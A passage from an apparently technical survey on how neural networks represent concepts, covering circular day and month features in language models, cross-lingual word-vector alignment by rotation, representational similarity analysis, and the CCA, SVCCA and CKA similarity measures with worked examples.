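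A circle has two coordinates, so it could be just two ordinary features. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. The circles came close to meeting this standard. They still lie in a flat plane within the model's space, so they contradict only the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single line.

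To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so a model can have a structure without being able to use it.

They then moved Monday's point to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of its vector to the average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with the other day's. So two coordinates carry nearly all the information about the day that these models need for the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 paper by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, reports that Llama solves problems about such cycles with ordinary base-10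 addition, so the circle may be only part of the method.

It is also unclear whether positions between the days mean anything. In Mistral 7B, the vector for "very early on Monday" lay toward Sunday and the one for "very late on Monday" toward Tuesday, which suggests a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers another explanation, that the context shifts the vectors of all seven days together. The paper takes 49,678 web passages that end in a day of the week, replaces that day with each of the seven in turn, and subtracts the average of the seven vectors to remove any common shift. It argues that the days form separate spokes rather than a continuous ring.

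### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word vectors arrange the months in a circle if how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them. The proof builds on the earlier result that word2vec-style training keeps the strongest modes of a table whose entries approximate pointwise mutual information (PMI).

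Four seasons are enough to show the idea. Suppose their entries in the table are:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.4, 0, −1.4, 0), which is 1.4 times the pattern, so the pattern is a mode of strength 1.4. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another mode of the same strength, and the remaining two modes have strengths 1.0 and 0.2. With only the two strongest modes kept, spring is at (0.84, 0), summer at (0, 0.84), autumn at (−0.84, 0) and winter at (0, −0.84), evenly spaced on a circle.

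For twelve months, let c(k) be the entry for two months that are k months apart. Then, for every month i,

Σⱼ c(i − j)·cos(2πj/12) = λ·cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σₖ c(k)·cos(2πk/12)

The same holds, with the same λ, if sines replace the first two cosines. Each month therefore gets one coordinate proportional to a cosine and one proportional to a sine, with equal weights, so the months lie on a circle. Waves that complete more than one cycle a year are also modes. They are weaker if co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval between months, and they add ripples to the circle in further dimensions.

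Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The main components for American states also varied gradually across the map, as the theory predicts for places.

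Most departures from the theory have simple explanations. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but Gemma can use context to distinguish the month from the verb. The curve of years in Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. The theory also correctly predicts the relative strengths of the components but usually not their absolute size. The proof covers only word vectors, so Gemma's agreement with the theory is still unexplained.

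### Erasing the pairs of months

The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all such sentences, but they made a milder change, setting the 144 entries for pairs of months to 0, the chance level, in their table for 25,000 words. Deleting the sentences would have pushed those entries toward −2, the value for words that never occur together. With 1,000 numbers per word, the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the original entries.

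The reason is the same as for "king" and "queen" in the binary-attribute model. Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August", so the time of year affects a large part of the table and produces strong modes that a few missing entries can't disturb. Twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, while the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The vectors must also have few enough dimensions to leave out weaker modes, since full-dimensional vectors would reproduce the erased entries. Karkada and colleagues ran this test only on word vectors and did not retrain a language model.

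Counts of word pairs may not be the whole explanation for language models, which learn from long contexts that rarely occur twice. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, assumed that a context can have several possible next words, so that contexts with similar meanings share some of them. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) dropped this assumption and trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, such as a dark red small circle, each with exactly one of eight answers, such as "red circle". Nothing in these answers indicates that "red circle" is closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

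Early in training, the models' vectors nevertheless grouped the inputs by shared colour and shape. With enough training and a large enough model, this grouping faded and the distances between the eight answers became more equal. Individual words such as "dark red" still occurred with several answers, so pair counts could have produced the early grouping even here. The fading is harder to explain with a theory based only on counts, because the counts stayed the same throughout training.

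## Comparing two vector spaces by rotation or by their tables of distances

Researchers could easily see that word vectors and Gemma 2 both arrange the months in a circle, because a circle is a simple shape that they knew to look for. Comparing two whole spaces is harder, because their axes are arbitrary and don't correspond. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) explains that even in two models trained on the same text, words can have the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates. The cosine between the vector of "cat" in one model and its vector in the other is therefore meaningless.

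There are two classic ways around this. One is to find a rotation, or some other simple map, that carries one space onto the other, and then compare the words directly. The other is to measure the distances between words within each space and compare the two tables of distances, which requires no map.

### Translating words with a matrix

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, used a map to translate words. They trained word vectors separately for each language, then looked for the matrix W that minimises

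Σ |Wxᵢ − yᵢ|²

where xᵢ is the vector of an English word and yᵢ the vector of its Spanish translation. To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by W and returns the Spanish word with the highest cosine similarity to the result.

They fitted W to the 5,000 most frequent words, which they had translated with Google Translate, and tested it on the next 1,000. They removed words with capital letters, since names are often the same in both languages. For comparison, they tried matching words by spelling and by counts of how often each word occurs near words in the dictionary. The percentages of correct first guesses were:

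| Direction | Spelling | Counts | Translation matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 13 | 19 | 33 |
| Spanish to English | 18 | 20 | 35 |
| English to Czech | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| Czech to English | 7 | 11 | 23 |

Training on billions of words of news raised accuracy from English to Spanish to 53 percent, and the right answer was among the first five guesses for 75 percent of words. The paper's best-known figure, almost 90 percent, also allows five guesses and covers only the half or so of the words with the closest matches. Many of the wrong guesses were close in meaning to the right answer. For "imperio" (empire), the first three guesses were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny", and for "millas" (miles) the first was "kilometers". Accuracy from English to Vietnamese was only 10 percent, partly because Vietnamese had many synonyms and only an exact match counted.

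Since W also works for words outside the dictionary, the two spaces must have a good deal of structure in common. Mikolov and colleagues' explanation is that speakers of all languages share the same world, in which, for example, a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. They also plotted the vectors of words for five numbers and five animals in English and Spanish, and the arrangements look very similar. The plots are weaker evidence than the translations, because the researchers rotated them by hand to bring out the similarity.

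An unrestricted matrix can stretch and flatten a space as well as rotate it. The best results from English to Spanish used vectors of 800 numbers for English words and 200 for Spanish words, so W necessarily discarded most of the English dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that a linear map can predict Spanish vectors from English ones, but not that the two spaces have the same shape.

### Finding the best rotation

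In 2015 Chao Xing and colleagues got better translations by restricting W to rotations and reflections. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason to prefer this restriction. A rotation preserves all dot products and distances, so the English vectors remain as good for English as they were. A rotation is also less able to fit chance patterns in the dictionary, because with 300 numbers per word it has only 44,850 adjustable numbers, compared with 90,000 for an unrestricted matrix.

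Finding the best rotation is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, after the bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. (The name is a little unfair, since a rotation does neither.) Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966. Because a rotation doesn't change the length of xᵢ, the error for one pair of words is

|Wxᵢ − yᵢ|² = |xᵢ|² + |yᵢ|² − 2yᵢ·(Wxᵢ)

The first two terms don't depend on W. The best rotation is therefore the one that maximises the sum of yᵢ·(Wxᵢ) over all pairs, which equals the sum of the products of matching entries in W and the matrix

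M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

Singular value decomposition writes M as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S has the non-negative strengths s₁, s₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With Z = UᵀWV, the sum becomes

s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + …

Z is a product of rotations, so it is a rotation too, and no entry of a rotation can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix. It follows that

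W = UVᵀ

In other words, one decomposes M and replaces all its strengths with 1.

For example, suppose "dog" is at (2, 0) and "perro" at (0, 2), while "two" is at (0, 1) and "dos" at (−1, 0). The rows of M are (0, −1) and (4, 0), and its strengths are 4 and 1. Replacing both strengths with 1 gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. This turn moves "horse", which wasn't in the dictionary, from (1.5, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.5), so one should look for "caballo" there.

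The error that remains after the best rotation is

Σ|xᵢ|² + Σ|yᵢ|² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

In the example, the error is 5 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 0, so the fit is perfect. With real vectors, the error is above zero, and its size measures how much the two spaces differ in shape.

### Dictionaries without paired words

The Procrustes solution needs a list of translations. Conneau and colleagues started without one, using only the overall shape of the two clouds of points. They trained a small network, the discriminator, to distinguish English vectors rotated by W from Spanish ones, while adjusting W to make the discriminator fail. If the two clouds have the same distinctive shape, W can make the discriminator fail only when the clouds lie on top of each other. They trained the discriminator on only the 50,000 most frequent words, because rare words have less reliable vectors.

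The result is a rough alignment, which the program then refines. It picks frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats these pairs as a dictionary, and uses the Procrustes formula to compute the best rotation for that dictionary.

The nearest neighbour is often a poor guess in spaces with many dimensions, because some words, called hubs, are close to a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore scored a candidate translation y of a word x by

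2cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.70 with Wx and an average of 0.68, while the right word has a cosine of 0.65 and an average of 0.50. The term r(Wx) is the same for both. Without it, the hub scores 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 and the right word scores 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.80, so the right word wins.

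These are the percentages of correct first guesses from English, all with this scoring rule:

| Into | Rotation from a 5,000-word dictionary | Discriminator only | Discriminator and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 18.6 | 28.2 |

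For Spanish, French and German, the program did as well without a dictionary as with one, even though its input contained no information about which English words corresponded to which foreign words. Researchers have since also translated between text-embedding models without paired texts.

The choice of text made a large difference. For English and Italian, accuracy with a dictionary rose from 44.9 to 63.7 percent when Conneau and colleagues replaced a general web corpus with Wikipedia and used a newer training method. They attribute only about two points of the gain to the method. The Wikipedias of different languages cover similar topics in a similar style, so their words have similar neighbours.

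### Where the alignment fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same program on other languages. They compared it with a rotation fitted to words that happen to be spelled the same in both languages, which takes no effort to collect. The percentages of correct first guesses were:

| Languages | No paired words | Identically spelled words | Graph difference |
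|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The program failed completely for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. A larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words also gave 0 percent. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that differences in grammar caused the failures, because Estonian and Finnish could be aligned with each other but not with English.

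The second column shows that a usable rotation exists even for Finnish, so the near-zero scores are mostly due to the program failing to find it. In about one run in ten, the program did find one for these three languages, with results similar to those for Turkish. But even with the help of identical words, accuracy was far lower for Finnish than for Spanish, which suggests that the spaces themselves are less alike.

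The last column gives a direct measure of this. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting graph with the graph for the words' translations. They summarised each graph by its Laplacian eigenvalues, which depend only on how the points are connected, and added up the squared differences between the two graphs' largest eigenvalues. The correlation between this sum and the program's accuracy had a strength of 0.89, which is impressive for such a simple measure, although it rests on eight language pairs. The measure also requires known translations, so it can't predict success for language pairs without a dictionary.

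Even closely related languages don't match by a stricter standard, which requires words and their translations to have exactly the same pattern of neighbours. Only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns met this standard when compared with its Spanish translations. A rotation can still be useful in such cases, because it only needs to bring a word closer to its translation than to other words.

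The program also failed for English and Spanish when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. Accuracy fell from 81.9 to 0 percent when the English vectors came from skip-gram and the Spanish ones from CBOW, word2vec's other design. Yet the CBOW vectors did about as well as skip-gram on a test of word similarity within Spanish. The shape of a space therefore depends on the training method and the text as well as the language.

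Using 40 dimensions per word instead of 300 raised accuracy for the three difficult languages, to 13.5 percent for Estonian, 15.3 percent for Finnish and 24.2 percent for Greek, but lowered it for the others. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2020) also found that neighbour graphs of different languages become more alike in fewer dimensions. This fits the theory that training learns the strongest patterns of co-occurrence first. Broad distinctions, such as the one between animals and vehicles, are likely to be common to all languages, while weaker patterns may be specific to one language or corpus.

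### Following words through time

The same problem arises when researchers train separate vectors on text from different periods to find out how words' meanings have changed. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky used the Procrustes solution to rotate each period's vectors onto those of the next, so they could measure how far each word had moved. Plain count vectors don't need this step, because their columns have fixed meanings.

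*Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) describes the rotation method as still the predominant approach. But the method is partly circular, because the rotation is reliable only if it is fitted to words that kept their meaning, and those are not known in advance. It is commonly fitted to all shared words, which can make a changed word look too similar to its former self, because the rotation is chosen to reduce the movement of every word, including that one. *Fake it Till You Make It* (2021) gives "bit" as an example of a changed word, which acquired the sense of a binary digit. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, fits the rotation to a fixed list of 210 words rather than to all shared words.

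Random variation in training also makes words appear to change in meaning. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) deals with this by training 80 sets of vectors for each period, rotating them onto one another and averaging them before comparing periods.

Hamilton and colleagues drew two general laws from their measurements. Frequent words change their meaning more slowly than rare ones, and among words of similar frequency, those with more meanings change faster. In 2017 Haim Dubossarsky, Daphna Weinshall and Eitan Grossman tested such laws on a control corpus, in which they had shuffled the texts across periods so that no word could really have changed. If the laws described language, they should not have held in this corpus. The link between frequency and rate of change largely remained, and the researchers concluded that it was mostly an artefact of the method.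 They also attributed most of the link between number of meanings and rate of change to frequency.

Such an artefact could arise because a rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so it differs more between any two samples of text, even samples from the same year. The control shows that one has to compare a distance between two aligned spaces with the distance that would appear without any change. It doesn't show that rotation is useless for finding individual words that changed.

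### From psychology to tables of distances

The idea of comparing distances instead of coordinates came from psychology and neuroscience, and reached research on word vectors only later. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how something in the mind could resemble something in the world. They argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this correspondence between the relations among representations and the relations among the things represented a second-order isomorphism.

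*Representation is representation of similarities* (Edelman, 1998) bases a theory of vision on this principle. In this theory, the visual system describes a shape by how strongly it resembles a few familiar reference shapes, which preserves the similarities between objects without reconstructing each object's geometry. Edelman points out that, for a suitable set of objects, knowing which pairs are closer together than others is enough to recover the whole arrangement, apart from its position, size and orientation. Psychologists had long relied on this fact in multidimensional scaling, which turns people's similarity ratings into a map, such as Henley's map of 30 mammals.

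A dispute in philosophy led to a similar method for networks. Paul Churchland had proposed that a concept's meaning is its position in a network's space of activations. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this only makes sense if two people have the same space, which one can't establish without already knowing what each dimension means. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the dimensions don't matter, because one can compute the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlate the two lists, even if the networks have different numbers of units.

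Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the same light measurements in one of four formats, which they compared to the senses of different species. Networks that used the same format but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. For three of the formats, correlations between networks with different formats were above 0.8.

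In a second experiment, the average correlation between networks with 3 to 10 hidden units was 0.93, although their correlation with the raw inputs was only 0.23. This is good evidence that the size of the network and its starting weights made little difference. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because the distances in the three formats whose networks agreed were already correlated at about 0.6 or more before any training. A fourth format, which just numbered the samples, was almost uncorrelated with the others, and in the second experiment the networks that used it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that received the measurements.

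### Representational similarity analysis

The method became widely known through Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*. They wanted to compare brain activity, behaviour and computer models, and faced the problem that no unit of a model corresponds to any particular nerve cell or to any voxel, a small cube of brain tissue whose activity a scanner measures. Brains of different people, let alone of people and monkeys, don't match voxel by voxel either. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise distances between inputs. It has four steps:

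1. Give both systems the same inputs and record a vector for each input.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once.
4. Shuffle the labels of the inputs in one table many times, and see how often the correlation is as high as the real one.

Researchers can choose the measure of distance. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes the original choice as 1 minus the correlation between two vectors, which is 0 for identical vectors, 1 for unrelated ones and 2 for opposite ones. *Examining Similarity Structure* (Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell, 2013) lists several other measures in use, including straight-line distance.

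Here is a small example with straight-line distances. Model A has two numbers per word and model B has three:

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| car | (4, 3) | (6, 2, 3) |
| bus | (4, 4) | (6, 3, 2) |

Four words make six pairs, with these distances:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| cat–car | 5.00 | 7.00 |
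| cat–bus | 5.66 | 7.00 |
| dog–car | 4.24 | 6.71 |
| dog–bus | 5.00 | 6.40 |
| car–bus | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space would leave it unchanged. If someone swapped the labels "dog" and "car" in model B, the correlation would drop to −0.47.

The four labels in step 4 can be arranged in 24 ways, and eight of these keep the two animals together and the two vehicles together. All eight give a correlation between 0.96 and 0.99, even the ones that match "cat" with "bus" and "dog" with "car". The high score therefore comes from the gap between animals and vehicles, and is little evidence that the models agree about cats. The offsets of shuffled word pairs had the same problem. The colour experiment also calls for caution, because all the networks had learned to separate the same five groups.

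### How the two approaches are related

If two tables of distances match exactly, a rotation and a shift can carry one space exactly onto the other. In practice the match is always imperfect, and the two approaches then differ. A rotation maps each word to a position in the other space, so it can be used to translate "horse" or to find a word that has moved. RSA gives one number for the whole set of inputs, but it works even when one of the systems has no coordinates, as with a table of people's similarity ratings.

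Both methods normally require knowing which inputs correspond across the two systems. VecMap, a translation program described in *Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024), doesn't need this information because it uses a table of similarities to find a first rotation. For each word, it takes the cosines with the other words of the same language and sorts them by size. The sorted lists for "dog" and "perro" should look alike, and comparing them doesn't require knowing which words produced the entries. Matching the lists gives a rough first dictionary, and the program then alternates between computing the best rotation and improving the dictionary.

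Mikolov, Le and Sutskever cited none of the work by Shepard, Edelman, or Laakso and Cottrell, and the two lines of research developed separately for years, until researchers began to apply RSA to language models. In 2019 Samira Abnar and colleagues used RSA to compare the layers of four language models with one another and with brain scans of people reading a story. The models differed surprisingly strongly. The scans seemed to reflect shallow processing of the text, with no evidence of deeper processing that combines information from several sentences.

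In the same year, Grzegorz Chrupała and Afra Alishahi used RSA to compare the vectors that networks assign to sentences with the sentences' grammatical structure. Syntax trees have no coordinates, so they can't be rotated to match the vectors. The researchers instead measured how similar two trees are by counting the fragments they share, then checked whether sentences with similar trees also have similar vectors. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), now a common measure for comparing networks, works similarly but uses Gram matrices instead of tables of distances.

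## From canonical correlation to centered kernel alignment

Before CKA, researchers compared networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936. CCA finds the most correlated linear combinations of two sets of variables. Manaal Faruqui and Chris Dyer also used it in 2014 to improve word vectors with the help of a second language. In 2017, Samuel Smith and colleagues found that a rotation aligned languages better than CCA did. The case for CKA is similar, because CCA ignores differences between two spaces that a rotation would preserve.

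### Correlating combinations of units

A unit is one coordinate of a layer, and its values for all the inputs form one column of the representation. Given two representations X and Y of the same inputs, CCA chooses a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = the highest possible correlation between Xw and Ys, over all weights w and s

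It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, whose correlation is ρ₂. This continues until there are as many pairs as columns in the smaller representation.

For example, suppose the two units of model A have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) on four inputs, and the two units of model B are the sum and the difference of A's units. No unit of B has a correlation above 0.71 with any unit of A. But half the sum of B's units is A's first unit, and half their difference is A's second, so both canonical correlations are 1.

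CCA first "whitens" each representation, transforming it so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations are then the singular values of the product of the two whitened matrices. The Procrustes solution uses the same singular value decomposition, so CCA amounts to whitening both spaces and then finding the best rotation. Because whitening removes any stretch, multiplying X by an invertible matrix doesn't change the result. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives two standard ways to turn the correlations into one score, taking their mean or the mean of their squares.

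### SVCCA and how layers settle

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied CCA to deep networks and addressed one of its weaknesses, which is that it gives a faint direction, one with little variation, as much weight as a strong one. Suppose layer A has 50 directions, layer B has the same 50 plus 150 of faint noise, and layer C has the same 50 plus 150 useful ones. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 whether it compares A with B or with C, so it doesn't distinguish the noise from the useful directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore starts with a singular value decomposition of each layer and keeps only enough directions to account for 99 percent of the variation, which removes most of the noise in B. It then runs CCA on the directions it kept and averages the correlations.

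Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two networks from different random weights and looked for directions that the networks shared. When they restricted a layer of 512 units to the top 25 of these directions, the network was nearly as accurate as before. Reaching the same accuracy with random units, or with the most active ones, required keeping far more than 25. The shared directions were spread over many units, since even 100 well-chosen units could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions.

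Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer during training with its own final state. Apart from the very top layers, those closest to the input settled first. The team then tried "freeze training", which stops updating the layers one after another, starting with the one closest to the input. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

### Weighting the directions

A year later, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many of the correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing after the network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled ones soon had little in common with later versions of the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions were mostly noise,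 and that a plain mean underestimates similarity by counting them fully. Projection-weighted CCA uses a weighted mean instead:

score = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ·zⱼ|

Here hᵢ lists the values of the i-th canonical combination over all inputs, scaled to length 1, and zⱼ lists the values of unit j. A combination therefore gets more weight if it accounts for more of the layer's activity. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so swapping the layers can change the score.

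Morcos and colleagues used the measure to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. All five networks in the second group had the same shuffled labels. The early layers were about equally similar in both groups. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were more similar to one another than those trained on shuffled labels, which differed from one another as much as from the networks trained on true labels.

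They also found that wider networks, with more units per layer, were more alike than narrow ones. The distance between networks correlated with test accuracy at −0.96, and they suggested that it could predict accuracy without test data. That is a bold reading, because they had varied the width, which affects both distance and accuracy. In another experiment, 200 networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates (the size of the training steps), although many had similar accuracy.

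The study also covered recurrent language models, the kind of network that produced the vectors for the first analogy test. Their lower layers also settled before their higher ones, and the weighted mean showed this much more clearly than the unweighted mean.

### Why ignoring every linear map is too much

Raghu and colleagues had a good argument for a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map. If one multiplies a layer's representation by an invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the network's output stays the same. The same freedom lets one stretch word vectors while shrinking context vectors.

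Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that such a measure is useless for layers with at least as many units as there are inputs. Consider three inputs in two models with three units each:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| dog | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| car | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |

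The cat is close to the dog in model A but close to the car in model B. The rows of each table are linearly independent, so both matrices are invertible, and the invertible matrix A = X⁻¹Y satisfies XA = Y. A measure that is unaffected by invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation. The same argument applies when there are more units than inputs, because one can add rows to both matrices until they are square and invertible. The score therefore doesn't depend on where the inputs lie, as long as the rows are independent.

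This is a practical problem, because some layers of image networks have more units than there are images in the training set. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that training is sensitive to stretching. Even in a simple linear network, gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, learns along the directions of greatest variation first. The amount of variation along each direction also carries information. When they trained the same network twice from different random weights, a layer's two largest principal components looked much alike both times. CCA ignores the amount of variation, so it would give two networks that matched only in their large components the same score as two that matched only in their small ones.

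They therefore wanted a measure that stays the same when a representation is rotated or rescaled as a whole, but changes when it is stretched more in some directions than in others. Such a measure can't also stay the same when each unit is rescaled separately. Any invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of individual coordinates, followed by another rotation, so a measure unaffected by rotations and separate rescalings would be unaffected by every invertible linear map.

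### Building CKA

The first step is to replace each representation with its Gram matrix, XXᵀ or YYᵀ, which rotation leaves unchanged. Both tables have one row and one column per input, so one can compare them entry by entry. Multiplying matching entries and adding up the products gives

Σᵢⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand side takes each unit of X with each unit of Y, multiplies their values input by input, adds them up and squares the result. Comparing how two models relate the inputs is therefore the same calculation as comparing all their units in pairs. This also saves work when there are many more inputs than units.

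The second step is centering, which subtracts each unit's average from its values. Without centering, a component shared by all inputs can dominate the comparison, as it does for cosines in GPT-2. If two models each have an extra unit that is always 10, every dot product between inputs rises by 100, and the two tables of dot products look nearly identical even if the models are otherwise unrelated. For a Gram matrix K with n inputs, the centered version is HKH, where H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry.

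Dividing the sum for the centered tables by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. With ordinary dot products, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each unit of one model and each unit of the other.

HSIC still depends on scale, because doubling every value in Y multiplies it by four. The last step removes this by normalising:

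CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, which leaves the cosine between the two centered Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. For centered X and Y, this becomes the linear CKA formula:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The parts of this formula appeared in earlier work. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) used centered alignment to build better kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. Linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976.

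### A square and a rectangle

Suppose one model places four inputs at the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and another places them at the corners of a rectangle, (±2, ±1). Each unit of the second model is a multiple of the matching unit of the first, so both canonical correlations are 1 and CCA gives a perfect score.

Both sets of points are already centered. Each Gram matrix has 16 entries, four of each of these kinds:

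| Pair of inputs | Square | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| An input with itself | 2 | 5 |
| Differ only in the second coordinate | 0 | 3 |
| Differ only in the first coordinate | 0 | −3 |
| Differ in both | −2 | −5 |

The products of matching entries add up to 4 × (10 + 0 + 0 + 10) = 80. The squared entries add up to 32 for the square and 272 for the rectangle, so

CKA = 80 / (√32 × √272) = 80 / 93.3 = 0.86

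The short formula gives the same result. XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are diagonal, with entries (4, 4), (16, 4) and (8, 4), so ‖YᵀX‖² = 64 + 16 = 80.

Linear CKA is a version of CCA that gives more weight to strong directions. If the principal components of X have directions uᵢ and strengths λᵢ, and those of Y have directions vⱼ and strengths μⱼ, then the mean squared canonical correlation is proportional to Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)², while linear CKA is proportional to Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)². But stretching lowers CKA only up to a point. For a rectangle at (±10, ±1), CKA is 0.71, and further stretching barely lowers it, although the second model has by then almost lost one of its two distinctions.

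### The kernel version

Linear CKA can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose one model has a single unit with the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and another model has a single unit with the values 1, 0 and 1 on the same inputs. The second unit's values are the squares of the first's, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is 0.

The kernel version replaces the dot products in the Gram matrix with another measure of similarity between inputs and leaves the other steps unchanged. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

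k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²)

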